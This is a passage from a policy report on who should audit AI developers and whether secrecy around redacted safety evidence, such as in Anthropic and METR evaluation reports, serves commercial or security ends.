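An "auditor" must also have a defined task and a duty of confidentiality. Otherwise, a competitor could get access by setting up an auditing firm. Anthropic's criteria include expertise and financial independence from the company under review, and METR's security incidents are a reason to require good security as well. The developer shouldn't decide alone who qualifies, because it could then exclude its critics.

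### Commercial and security reasons for secrecy

One view is that secrecy mostly protects companies' commercial interests. Anthropic's explanation of the November redactions supports this, since it was about other AI developers, not criminals. A deployer that hides its supplier's name usually protects its profits more than its security. The four-company exercise also supports this view, because METR could publish nearly all the evidence relevant to its safety conclusions.

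But commercial secrets can matter for safety too. If AI research is accelerating as quickly as METR thinks, publishing the techniques behind the acceleration could leave less time to prepare for more capable models. Anyone who wants developers to slow down therefore has a reason to support keeping those techniques secret, though a company that benefits from a secret is not a reliable judge of whether the public also benefits. An auditor could judge this separately for each redaction. METR did assess Anthropic's redactions to the Opus 4.6 report, using four criteria.

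The opposing view is that disclosure mostly helps adversaries. This is clearly true of weights, because a thief with a copy needs nothing more from the developer. It is also true of new, unfixed flaws and of classifier details that would show an attacker which words to avoid. The argument is much weaker for facts that attackers can easily find out. Anthropic argued in its misuse report that "security through obscurity" no longer works against hackers who use AI to search the internet for weaknesses. That claim was about internet-connected systems, but AI could also automate the search for a product's base model or system prompt.

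More evidence about why companies keep things secret would help settle the disagreement. METR's table of redacted evidence separates what METR could discuss from what it could not. If evaluators also recorded whether each redaction was meant to prevent misuse, protect against competitors or protect someone's privacy, readers could see how often a company relied on each reason without learning the secrets.
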